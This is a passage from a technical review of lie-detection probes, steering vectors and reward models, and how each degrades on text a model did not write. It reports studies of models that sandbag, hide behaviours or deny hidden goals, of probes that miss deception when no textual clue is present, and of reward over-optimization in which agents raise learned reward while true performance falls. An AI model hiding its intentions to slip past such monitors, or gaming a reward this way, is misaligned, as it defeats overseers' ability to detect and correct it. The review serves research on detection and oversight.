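Detectors with better rankings still missed most lies at strict thresholds. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest replies in each benchmark dataset, the best of their six detectors caught 47% of Llama's lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied detectors trained on short factual statements or on another lie dataset to DolusChat. They set thresholds to catch a chosen share of the lies, and the mismatch between datasets could raise false alarms to impractical levels.

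### Lies and honest replies in the same words

Comparing lies and honest replies that consist of the same sentence is the clearest way to rule out differences in wording. Al Zami and colleagues tested their scripted-denial direction this way, using replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." The table compares that direction with a probe trained on instruction pairs. Qwen's fixed reply was slightly different, and Gemma's replies shared only their opening sentence.

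| Model | Lies / honest replies | Scripted-denial direction | Instruction-pair probe | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.840 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.602 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The scripted-denial direction beat the random directions on every model except Gemma, though only narrowly on Qwen. On Llama, both methods based on outside text beat the probe trained on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, which scored 0.686, no better than a random direction can score by luck. This shows that a well-chosen scripted contrast can detect a signal in a model's own lies that a probe trained on a larger set of on-policy lies misses. It doesn't show that scripted text is better in general, because most of the lies used to train the probe were presumably not denials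 of knowledge.

That something may be knowledge of the answer, or only the type of question. Outside this narrow setting, the scripted-denial direction was unreliable. When a fine-tuned Llama denied knowing the user's gender, the direction scored 0.861, slightly above the 0.824 cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions. It scored 0.440 on a similar fine-tuned Mistral and 0.277 on lies Gemma was instructed to tell.

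### Clues in the text

Even when a model writes its own lies, the transcript may reveal them, for example if the system prompt tells the model to deceive or the model says in its reasoning that it will. A probe that detects such clues adds little to a text monitor, and it may fail on a model that hides its intentions better.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured this problem, known as textual leakage, for sandbagging, flattery and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

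These losses may have more than one cause. A system prompt that orders a model to sandbag is a clue for the probe, but it is also why the model sandbags, so a researcher who deletes it before rerunning the model may remove legitimate information too. The specially trained models avoid this problem, but their behaviour may be a reflex, with no intention for a probe to find.

When testing fine-tuned models, Al Zami and colleagues checked for clues in the text by running the same transcripts through the original model. One fine-tuned version of Llama answered falsely whenever a certain kind of greeting appeared. The scripted-denial direction scored 0.943 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.937 on those of the original model, which had never learned to lie in this way. The trigger was visible in the text, so the high score was not evidence that the direction had detected lying.

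A model's written reasoning is especially useful for detecting its lies. Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief, and checked that each model showed it in its reasoning. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny it, and then does so. A language model that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The instruction-pair probe scored only 0.52, and a new probe, trained on conversations that end by asking whether the model lied, scored 0.65. The comparison favours the language model that read the reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

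Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When the lies came from a prompt, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. The poor results on lies that models were trained to tell are therefore more likely to reflect how the models came to lie than how capable they were.

Reasoning also made a difference in Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition with both fine-tuned and prompted liars. Al Zami and colleagues ran their detectors on eight of its ten test sets. Their role-play direction averaged 0.705 without the reasoning and 0.799 with it. The instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784 without the reasoning, which would have placed it fifth among 30 entries. The winner, which had the suspect model judge its own transcript, averaged 0.868. Detectors trained on scripted text were therefore still fairly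 competitive on lies that the models wrote.

Some probes also seem to detect deception that a model never puts into words. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues report such cases, including the two models described earlier that both denied a hidden goal. The wording could not explain that result, but the models had different weights, so a probe could have detected which model produced the activations rather than deception. A stricter test would use a single model and a sentence that is true in one context and a lie in another, with nothing in the prompt that reveals which is which.

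## Steering vectors from written examples or from the model's own replies

Researchers also build steering vectors, which change what a model writes, from the contrasting sets of text they use to train lie detectors. Flaws in the examples have a more direct effect here, because the vector includes any consistent difference between the two sets, even a difference in who wrote them, and the researcher adds all of it to the model's activations.

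### The difference of means

Most steering vectors use the subtraction of averages introduced earlier, usually on pairs of examples. Let h(x, y) be the activation at one layer for a prompt x and a reply y, either at one token or averaged over the reply. If y⁺ shows the trait and y⁻ does not, the vector from N pairs is

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Steering then replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

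Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this v is the single shift from the negative examples to the positive ones that minimizes the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. The proof is short because the mean is always the constant with the smallest squared error. But v isn't specific to the trait. If the positive examples are also longer, or come from another author, v includes those differences too.

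### Four ways to fill the formula

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used almost no reply text. They took multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They collected the activations at the final letter of each copy.

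The researchers chose both letters for the model, so the letters are off-policy, but a single letter is too short to show an author's style. The main unwanted difference is between "A" and "B", which always produce different activations. This difference cancels out if each letter is the positive answer equally often.

Although these vectors came from a contrast between two forced answer letters, they also changed text that Llama 2 wrote itself. For all seven behaviours tested, adding the vector made the behaviour more common in free-form answers, as rated by GPT-4, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

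Other vectors come from longer written texts. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for joy, made by averaging activations over texts labelled joyful and subtracting the average for other styles. Unless someone has matched the texts, the two groups can also differ in topic, length and author. To reduce these differences, *VSPO* (2026) has the model being steered write a reply and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite it twice, once towards each extreme of the trait. Both versions have the same topic and editor, so most of the editor's style cancels out, as it does for a probe when one author writes both classes.

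The model can also write both sets of examples itself. In the persona-vectors method, which another group published in 2025, the model answers the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) applies the method to 36 writing traits, such as emojis and rhyme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions and instructions, small Qwen and Llama models wrote the replies, and a judge model filtered out replies that did not follow the instructions.

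Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did something similar for honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In each of 50 training scenarios, the system prompt described a failure by the model, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They used a classifier to find the direction, but the result closely matched the difference of means.

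Both sides in this design have the same author, but they differ in instruction and content. An honest reply admits the missed flaw and a dishonest one avoids the subject, so the vector may represent admitting fault as well as honesty. Researchers must also choose whether to keep the system prompt when they collect activations. Keeping it includes the effect of the instruction in the vector, while dropping it creates the mismatch between text and context described earlier.

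The honesty direction worked fairly well. When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to deflect, steering raised its honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method. Coherence was between 87 and 89, partly because the researchers chose layers and strengths that kept it at 90% or more of its normal level. The direction also doubled the rate at which a separate test uncovered hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, so its effect wasn't limited to lies requested by a prompt.

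*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) leaves out the reply. Clark compared prompts such as "You are honest… What is the capital of France?" with the same prompts using "dishonest" instead of "honest", and collected activations at the last token before any answer. The two activations were about 95% the same. Clark argues that because the model would go on to answer differently, the remaining difference must contain some of the information that determines which answer it gives.

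Without a reply, the question of who wrote it does not arise, but the persona word may still add more than the trait to the vector. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests to lie might already be preparing a refusal, and the vector would then contain refusal too. AntiPaSTO uses these contrasts to train a small change to the model's weights rather than adding a difference of means, because simple averaging failed entirely in Clark's tests.

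| Contrast | Who writes the reply | What may differ besides the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | The researcher, one letter | "A" and "B", unless balanced |
| Written texts | People or other models | Topic, length, format and author |
| Replies under opposing instructions | The model | The instruction and what the replies admit or deny |
| Prompts cut off before the reply | Nobody | Other effects of the persona word, such as a coming refusal |

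### When people write only one side

Some methods for imitating a user's writing style take the positive text from a person and the negative text from a model. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 3 8B's activations as it read text a user had written, then subtracted its activations on its own replies to the same requests.

The two sides differ in other ways too. Before the user's text, the model sees examples of that user's other writing, and the researchers also add a general style vector for that user to its activations. Before its own reply, it sees examples from other users and gets no such vector. If these effects simply add up, the vector for user u is roughly

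v_u = s_u + a + c

Here s_u is how the user's style differs from the average person's, a is the difference between human writing and Llama's, and c is the effect of the different contexts and the added vector. The subject of the text mostly cancels out because both sides answer the same request, but a remains because human text appears on only one side.

For personalization, a may even help, because it moves chatbot prose towards human prose and the goal is text that resembles what a particular person would write. The measures of success also reward this shift. One counts overlap with the user's real text, and another has GPT-5 rate, among other things, how far the output departs from generic writing. On one benchmark, the method raised the average GPT-5 rating from 1.12 to 2.09 out of 5, but some of that gain could come from a alone. To find out how much of the gain has nothing to do with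 the particular user, one could steer with the average of many users' vectors. Averaging would cancel the individual styles and leave a + c, provided c is similar for everyone.

An earlier method uses another chatbot's replies instead of the reading model's own. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 read each user's text and a generic reply from GPT-3.5. They say it makes little difference which model writes the generic reply, which makes sense if chatbots differ from people in similar ways.

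The same design would spoil a vector meant to make a model honest. Suppose a developer takes honest answers from human experts and dishonest ones from the model, and the two sets differ by 1 unit along an honesty direction and 2 units along a perpendicular direction for human writing. The vector is (1, 2), with length √5 ≈ 2.24. Steering too strongly damages text, so suppose the developer limits the push to a length of 1. At that limit, the vector pushes the model 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 units towards honesty and 0.89 towards human writing. To get the full unit of honesty, the developer would have to push 2.24 times as hard as with a vector that pointed only towards honesty.

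In tests on summaries, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) found that strong steering made models less faithful to the source, and that steering towards positive sentiment occasionally made them invent positive events. An honesty vector that needs extra strength to overcome its authorship component could therefore make a model less accurate.

The authorship component may also change what a model says about itself. Ackerman and Panickssery built a vector from Llama's own text and human text, and it changed the model's claims of authorship. In open-ended answers, it could also make the model claim to be something it was not, and it affected whether the model used itself as an example. Their vector came from prompts that asked who had written a text, so a vector taken only from the difference between two authors' texts might have weaker effects. Still, an honesty test that asks a model about its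 nature or past actions could be measuring these effects instead of honesty.

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the effect of authorship without a chosen trait. They took a model's activations on reference replies from a dataset or a teacher model, and subtracted its activations on its own replies to the same questions. Adding the resulting vector while the model read a teacher's reply made that reply more probable, mainly when the teacher had reasoned at length before answering. Adding the dataset version while an untrained Qwen model solved maths problems moved the model towards the outside text but did not improve its accuracy.

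The direction depended more on whether the teacher reasoned at length than on its model family. Teachers from different families gave similar directions if both reasoned at length or neither did, but a reasoning and a non-reasoning teacher gave quite different ones, even within one family. The confound introduced by another model's text therefore varies with the kind of model that wrote it. A developer who pairs a model's short replies with a reasoning model's long ones will probably get a worse vector than one who borrows replies from a similar chatbot. These vectors also reflect more than authorship, since the reference answers were more likely to be correct.

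### How reliable the vectors are

Even without an obvious confound, steering can fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested answer-letter vectors on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, both now old. For each question, they measured how much the model favoured the letter for the target behaviour over the other letter at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the vector pushed the answer the wrong way.

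Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had balanced "A" and "B" in the training pairs, so the letters should have cancelled out of the vector. The model was still easier to steer towards "B" on one dataset and towards "A" on another. Balancing the examples for a feature removes that feature from the vector, but the model's response to the vector can still vary with context.

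The steering vectors worked less well on average when the system or user prompt changed, but they kept much of their effect. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for safety, because developers often want to steer a model away from what it would otherwise do.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict when steering would be unreliable, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the difference between the positive and negative example pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair, and when the positive and negative examples were further apart along the vector.

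Neither study isolates authorship. Tan and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt, and Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, but neither compared replies from different authors. Braun's predictors could even be misleading if the authors differ. Suppose the trait differences within pairs have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, so that they average to zero, and every pair also contains the same authorship difference of length 3, perpendicular to them. The vector is then almost pure authorship. The cosine between each pair's difference and the vector is

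3/√(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

By this measure the data looks excellent, although the vector contains nothing about the trait.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing forced text against freely chosen text. Some of its vectors used a forced answer letter, while others used activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model would choose a letter itself. Without a forced letter, the contrasting examples have to differ in their prompts instead, so the comparison changes more than the letter. The vectors pointed in different directions and differed in performance, but all had a positive effect on average. Braun's thesis also found that vectors from different kinds of prompt performed similarly well. The source of the contrast may therefore matter less than the difference in direction suggests, at least when the answer is one letter.

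Vectors built from a model's own replies can still work less well on new tasks. When Subbiah and colleagues moved their vectors from short questions to emails and summaries, many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. Some of these differences may come from measurement, because the two settings used different judges and rating scales.

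*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) goes further and concludes that steering can be expected to work only on the distribution the examples came from. This is too strong, because answer-letter vectors changed free-form text and the honesty direction of Herbster and colleagues helped with fine-tuned models. But it is a reasonable warning against assuming that a vector will work on other distributions.

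No published study appears to have compared the effects on behaviour and coherence of the same steering vector built from a model's own replies and from outside text. The existing evidence is indirect and cannot show which source is better, because the successes with forced letters and with own replies come from different models, traits and scales.

### Why detection is a different test

As with the entropy direction described earlier, a direction can track a property closely without controlling it. A probe with weights w only needs w · h to differ between the two kinds. For steering, the rest of the network has to respond to the change. If g(h) is the log-odds that the model gives the desired answer, a small push changes it by about

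Δg ≈ α ∇g · v

where ∇g is the direction in activation space that raises g fastest. Suppose a model stores its intention to lie in two coordinates, but its later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate would detect the intention perfectly, while pushing along that coordinate would change nothing.

Im and Li compared steering along the difference of means with steering along a trained classifier's weights. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), both directions clearly separated the positive and negative examples, but the difference of means produced the target answer 90% of the time and the classifier 82%. On questions about self-awareness, the figures were 80% and 36%. The classifier's vector can be much shorter than the difference of means, and the researchers multiplied it by at most 3, so its length may explain some of the gap.

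The difference of means can fail badly too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors extracted from activations with vectors trained directly to produce a behaviour, across nine behaviours and 18 models. On a scale where 0 is the unsteered model, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17. The extracted vectors nearly matched the trained ones at making models use bullet points, but they did no better than the unsteered model at producing French or pirate speech. Both kinds were added to the activations, so there were better vectors that extraction did not find. Training a vector on its effects might also avoid some confounds, but only if the training target does not reward the wrong author's style.

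When a detector scores only one model's replies, an authorship component mostly adds noise and a constant shift to the scores. In a steering vector, the full component pushes the model towards the other author's writing wherever the vector is added.

Some steering methods also depend on detection. Herbster and colleagues tested two that change a token's activation only when its score along the honesty direction falls below a threshold. These did less damage to the model's general abilities than steering every token equally. They set the threshold from the model's own honest and dishonest replies. If the threshold came from outside text instead, a constant difference in scores between that text and the model's own could make such a method steer nearly every token or almost none.

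## Reward models scoring a model they were not trained on

A reward model scores replies with its own weights, so it does not depend on the activations of the policy, the model that wrote them. Swapping the policy therefore changes only the text being scored and does not cause the mismatch of coordinates that breaks a probe. But developers also train the policy to raise the reward model's scores, so its replies become less and less like the ones that people or other models labelled. The scores can also depend on which replies the labellers compared.

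### What the pairwise loss fits

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The training described earlier minimizes the average negative logarithm of this probability for the answers that labellers preferred. This loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. It does not constrain the score of an answer that is not in the data, so any such score is an extrapolation.

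Even the answers in the data have no fixed score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what the best-fitting reward model does with unlimited data. For each answer y, it matches the average win rate against the other answers in the data:

average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average of P(y beats y′)

Both averages are over answers y′ sampled from the policy that produced the data. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce every preference exactly, the same scores satisfy this equation for any mix of answers. Otherwise, a different mix can give different scores even if the preferences don't change.

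Munos and colleagues give an example of preferences that the formula cannot reproduce. Three people each rank answers A, B and C consistently, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The left side of the equation rises with r(y), so the fitted scores rank the answers by their average win rates. In the table, one answer makes up half of the data and the other two make up a quarter each.

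| Most common answer | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 | C |
| B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | A |
| C | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 | B |

Suppose the policy mostly writes A. The reward model scores C highest, so training makes C common. A new reward model fitted to the new answers scores B highest, and the one after that scores A highest. A cycle is an extreme case, but whenever the formula fits preferences imperfectly, the scores depend to some extent on the data. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers who collect data in several rounds must retrain the reward model each round.

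Munos and colleagues' alternative to a reward model is a preference model, which takes both answers as input and estimates the chance that the first is preferred. In the ideal case, this estimate doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in the data, but with limited data it still does, because the model will be less accurate on rare answers. In a test on summaries, a judge model preferred the best policy trained with a preference model to one trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the two scoring models may differ in quality.

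### Why training makes the gap grow

Developers usually train the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The exponential makes overrated answers much more common. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the original policy's answers has a flaw that the reward model scores too highly, so that these answers score 5 and all others score 0. The reward model would look almost perfect on the original policy's answers, and a few hundred labelled ones would probably include none with this flaw. But the trained policy gives a flawed answer 13% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.5.

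Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers from an unchanged policy, has a milder version of this problem. The chance that at least one answer has the flaw is about 6% for 64 answers and 63% for 1,000.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) follows Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in describing over-optimization as a growing gap between the learned reward and the true one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already raised the concern, saying that a reward model should be accurate off-policy, in situations the agent has never visited. Otherwise the reward model can't steer the agent towards good behaviour it hasn't tried, or away from harmful behaviour.

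Leike and colleagues illustrated the danger with an Atari game. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game plummeted.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, found the same pattern in a small Llama agent playing a text game about household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The reward model, trained on 10,000 of the agent's own runs, scored each action. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its reward on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether they would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too.

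Starting with on-policy data did not prevent this failure. The data was on-policy when Choudhury collected it, but training then changed the policy.

### How accurate reward models stay on new answers

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of accuracy directly. They mostly used artificial tasks in which a simple rule gives the true reward. In one, the policy had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short reply. In another, it had to work through an arithmetic expression step by step. They trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs of answers, froze it, and used it to train the policy. At intervals they sampled new pairs from the policy and checked how often the reward model picked the better answer.

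Accuracy fell on most tasks, especially these two, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Part of the fall could be because a well-trained policy's answers may resemble one another and be harder to rank. But the pairs could still be ranked, since a reward model that Singhal and colleagues kept updating during training stayed better than chance, while the original one often did worse on the new answers.

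On all four artificial tasks, a policy trained on its own fresh answers, with a frozen reward model choosing the better one, still earned more true reward than a policy trained directly on the original pairs. In a task that rewarded different nouns, for example, the first policy scored 33.2 and the second scored 12. These policies were small by today's standards, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and could easily drift far from their starting point.

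The second method in that comparison, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with a fixed reference model π_ref. The trained policy then implies a reward of its own:

r(x, y) = β · log [π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Lin and colleagues tested whether this implied reward is as accurate on new answers as an explicit reward model. They trained both kinds from Google's Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from various models labeled with GPT-4's preferences. They then tested both on the same kind of prompts, but with answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had additional preference training. GPT-4 again chose the better answers. The explicit reward model was more accurate on both versions' answers.

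In a broader test with six datasets and three models, the two kinds of reward model did equally well on new examples from the training dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit model did better more than 90% of the time, by about 3 percentage points on average.

That advantage is small compared with the accuracy both kinds of reward model lost on other datasets. For Gemma 2B, the explicit reward model's accuracy fell from 77.5% on UltraFeedback to 65.6% on the other datasets, and the implied reward's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.0%. Most of this loss may not be due to who wrote the answers, because the other datasets also have different prompts and labellers.

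More recent models have the same difficulty with new datasets, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the next. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B reward model on preferences labelled by a smaller model. To improve transfer, they kept its activations close to those of the pretrained model. The larger model beat the smaller one by 0.33 points on the dataset it was trained on and by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, but it was 2.61 points behind on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

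### Scoring the steps of another model's solution

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A common way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from that point many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The label therefore depends on which model finishes the solution. From the same step, a weak model might succeed in 4 of 16 attempts and a stronger model in almost all of them. Changing the policy can thus change the correct label as well as the text being scored.

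Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used a more optimistic label. If a share q of the attempts succeed, the label is

(1/η) · ln(1 − q + q · e^η)

When η is very small, the label is close to q, the fraction of attempts that succeed. When η is very large, the label is close to 1 if any attempt succeeds. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, the label is 0.25 for η near zero, 0.48 for η = 2 and 0.86 for η = 10. If no attempt succeeds, the label is 0 for any η, even if a stronger model could have finished the solution.

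A Llama 3.1 8B scorer was trained on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model, then used to choose among solutions by OpenMath2, a stronger model. OpenMath2 solved 66.2% of a set of 500 maths problems with a single attempt at each. The table gives the percentage solved when the scorer chose among several attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Optimistic label, η = 10 | Share of successes | Any success |
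|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| 16 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| 64 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 68.8 |

All three kinds of label helped, although they came from a weaker model's attempts. The plain share did worst, perhaps because the weaker model's success rate understates how promising a step is for the stronger one. But the optimistic label also beat the other two when the scorer judged the DeepSeek model's own solutions, so its advantage may not come from better transfer.

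Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement beyond a few attempts to the policy exploiting a scorer trained on weaker solutions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. More attempts also helped little when the scorer was used on the DeepSeek model's own solutions. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter scorer did slightly worse with 64 attempts than with 16, even though it was trained on solutions from the model it was scoring. The study also did not test a scorer trained on OpenMath2's own solutions, which would show how much performance was lost by using a scorer trained on another model's solutions.

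The transfer may have been easier because the scorer and OpenMath2 were both built on Llama 3.1 8B. In a second swap, the scorer was again a Llama model, this time trained on solutions from a Mistral model and tested on solutions from a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose more slowly with the number of attempts than it did on the Mistral model's own maths solutions. With reward models that judged only the whole solution, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

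Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove why more attempts may not help. Suppose a share p of a policy's solutions to a problem are correct, and the scorer accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of choosing a correct solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) · α)

If half of the solutions are correct and the scorer accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the limit is 91%. If a new policy makes more convincing mistakes and the scorer accepts 40% of them, the limit drops to 71%, no matter how many solutions the policy writes. Rejecting correct solutions is less harmful, because the policy then only needs more attempts. The proof assumes that the scorer simply accepts or rejects each solution, whereas real scores are on a scale.

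Reward models often accept wrong steps even when scoring the model they were trained on. One Qwen process reward model that Agrawal and colleagues examined recognized 95% of correct steps on a benchmark but only 31% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to training data in which most steps are correct, since even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before the first mistake.

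Results were more encouraging for Choudhury's agents, where each scorer had learned from an earlier version of the agent. The initial agent completed 64.9% of unfamiliar household games by itself, and 67.9% when a scorer trained on its runs chose among 16 possible actions at each turn. The next version of the agent completed 73.9% by itself and 84.3% with the same scorer. The scorer therefore added about 14 completed games for the new agent, compared with 4 for the agent it had learned from, out of some 134. Training had kept the new agent close to the old one, so this was a much smaller change than swapping in an unrelated model.

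### Training a policy on another model's answers

DPO does not require a reward model, but developers still have to choose whose answers to train on. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training a policy on its own answers with training it on answers from a much larger model, usually Qwen2.5 72B. In each case, a fixed reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to every prompt, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the best one. The comparison tests preference training and does not measure how well a reward model transfers.

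Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with little training after its first fine-tuning, improved more with Qwen's answers than with its own. The larger Gemma and the Llama model, which had already received more post-training, did better with their own answers. The table shows the trained policies' results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the policy won against one version of GPT-4, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge.

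| Policy | Benchmark | Qwen's answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Arena-Hard | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AlpacaEval 2 | 50.7 | 50.4 |

The differences for Llama and the smaller Gemma are small enough to be noise. The choice of outside model could matter much more than whether to use outside answers or the model's own. Gemma 9B scored 65.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with answers from Llama 3.3 70B, but 57.2 with answers from Athene, another 70-billion-parameter model.

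Wang and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. The larger model's answers are better, but the policy would be less likely to write them. The better quality matters more for a weak policy with little post-training. This explanation fits the results, although Mistral-Base differs from the other policies in other ways besides its post-training.

The trade-off was partly avoidable. Wang and colleagues took only the first few words from Qwen and let the policy write the rest. For Gemma 9B, this gave about three-quarters of the reward increase from using Qwen's complete answers, and the new answers were almost as likely under Gemma as its own. The trained policy won 71.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 60.8% on Arena-Hard, better than with either model's answers alone. Llama improved too, to 50.6% and 37.9%. Openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. Both benchmarks measure helpfulness, and the training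 data did not target safety, so the method could work differently for training a model to refuse or to be honest.

### Keeping the scores up to date

The simplest remedy for outdated data is to sample and label new answers in every round. Lin and colleagues had Gemma 2B write eight answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, trained the policy on those pairs with DPO, and repeated. After two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, and to 11.1% with the reward implied by DPO. Resampling keeps the answers on-policy but leaves the reward model unchanged, so it can help only while the scores remain accurate.

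Leike and colleagues proposed updating the reward model as well, by having people give feedback throughout training. They could then correct loopholes as the agent found them. The difficulty is the cost of labelling. Singhal and colleagues reduced it by spending a small budget of trusted labels on the reward model and letting the reward model label the rest:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the better one.
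2. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
3. At intervals, a trusted source labels a small sample of the new pairs, often those with the closest scores.
4. These labels update the reward model, and the cycle starts again.

On the task of collecting common words, this method needed about 100 new trusted labels to reach a given reward, compared with 300 when the policy learned from trusted labels alone. It did not clearly reduce the number of labels needed on arithmetic. In a more realistic chat setting with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the updated reward model was more accurate than the frozen one early in training, but by less than in the artificial tasks. The policy also scored higher on the reward it was trained to maximize, but its AlpacaEval results did not consistently improve.

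On three of the four artificial tasks, letting the policy judge its own answers worked worse than keeping a separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the policy's noisy labels fed back into its own judgement. The separate reward model avoided this because it learned only from trusted labels.

For agents, the environment can sometimes supply the labels. In each round, Choudhury collected 10,000 runs of the current agent, scored every action by how well the runs containing it turned out, and trained a new reward model on those scores. A penalty then kept the next agent close to the current one, whose runs the reward model had learned from, rather than to the original agent. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. Gains levelled off within each round and resumed after the reward model was replaced. Relabelling is easy here because the game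 shows whether a task succeeded, but there is no such automatic check for honesty in a long conversation.

If new labels are too expensive, one alternative is to weight the old data. Exact importance weights are even less practical here than for a probe, because each example contains two answers, whose weights multiply. If each answer has a log-ratio of 40 nats, as in the earlier example of a 200-token reply, the weight of the pair is e^80.

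A method called WPO, which Wang and colleagues included in their tests, avoids such numbers by averaging over tokens instead of adding them up. Each answer of T tokens gets the weight

w = exp[(1/T) · Σ log(π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)²)]

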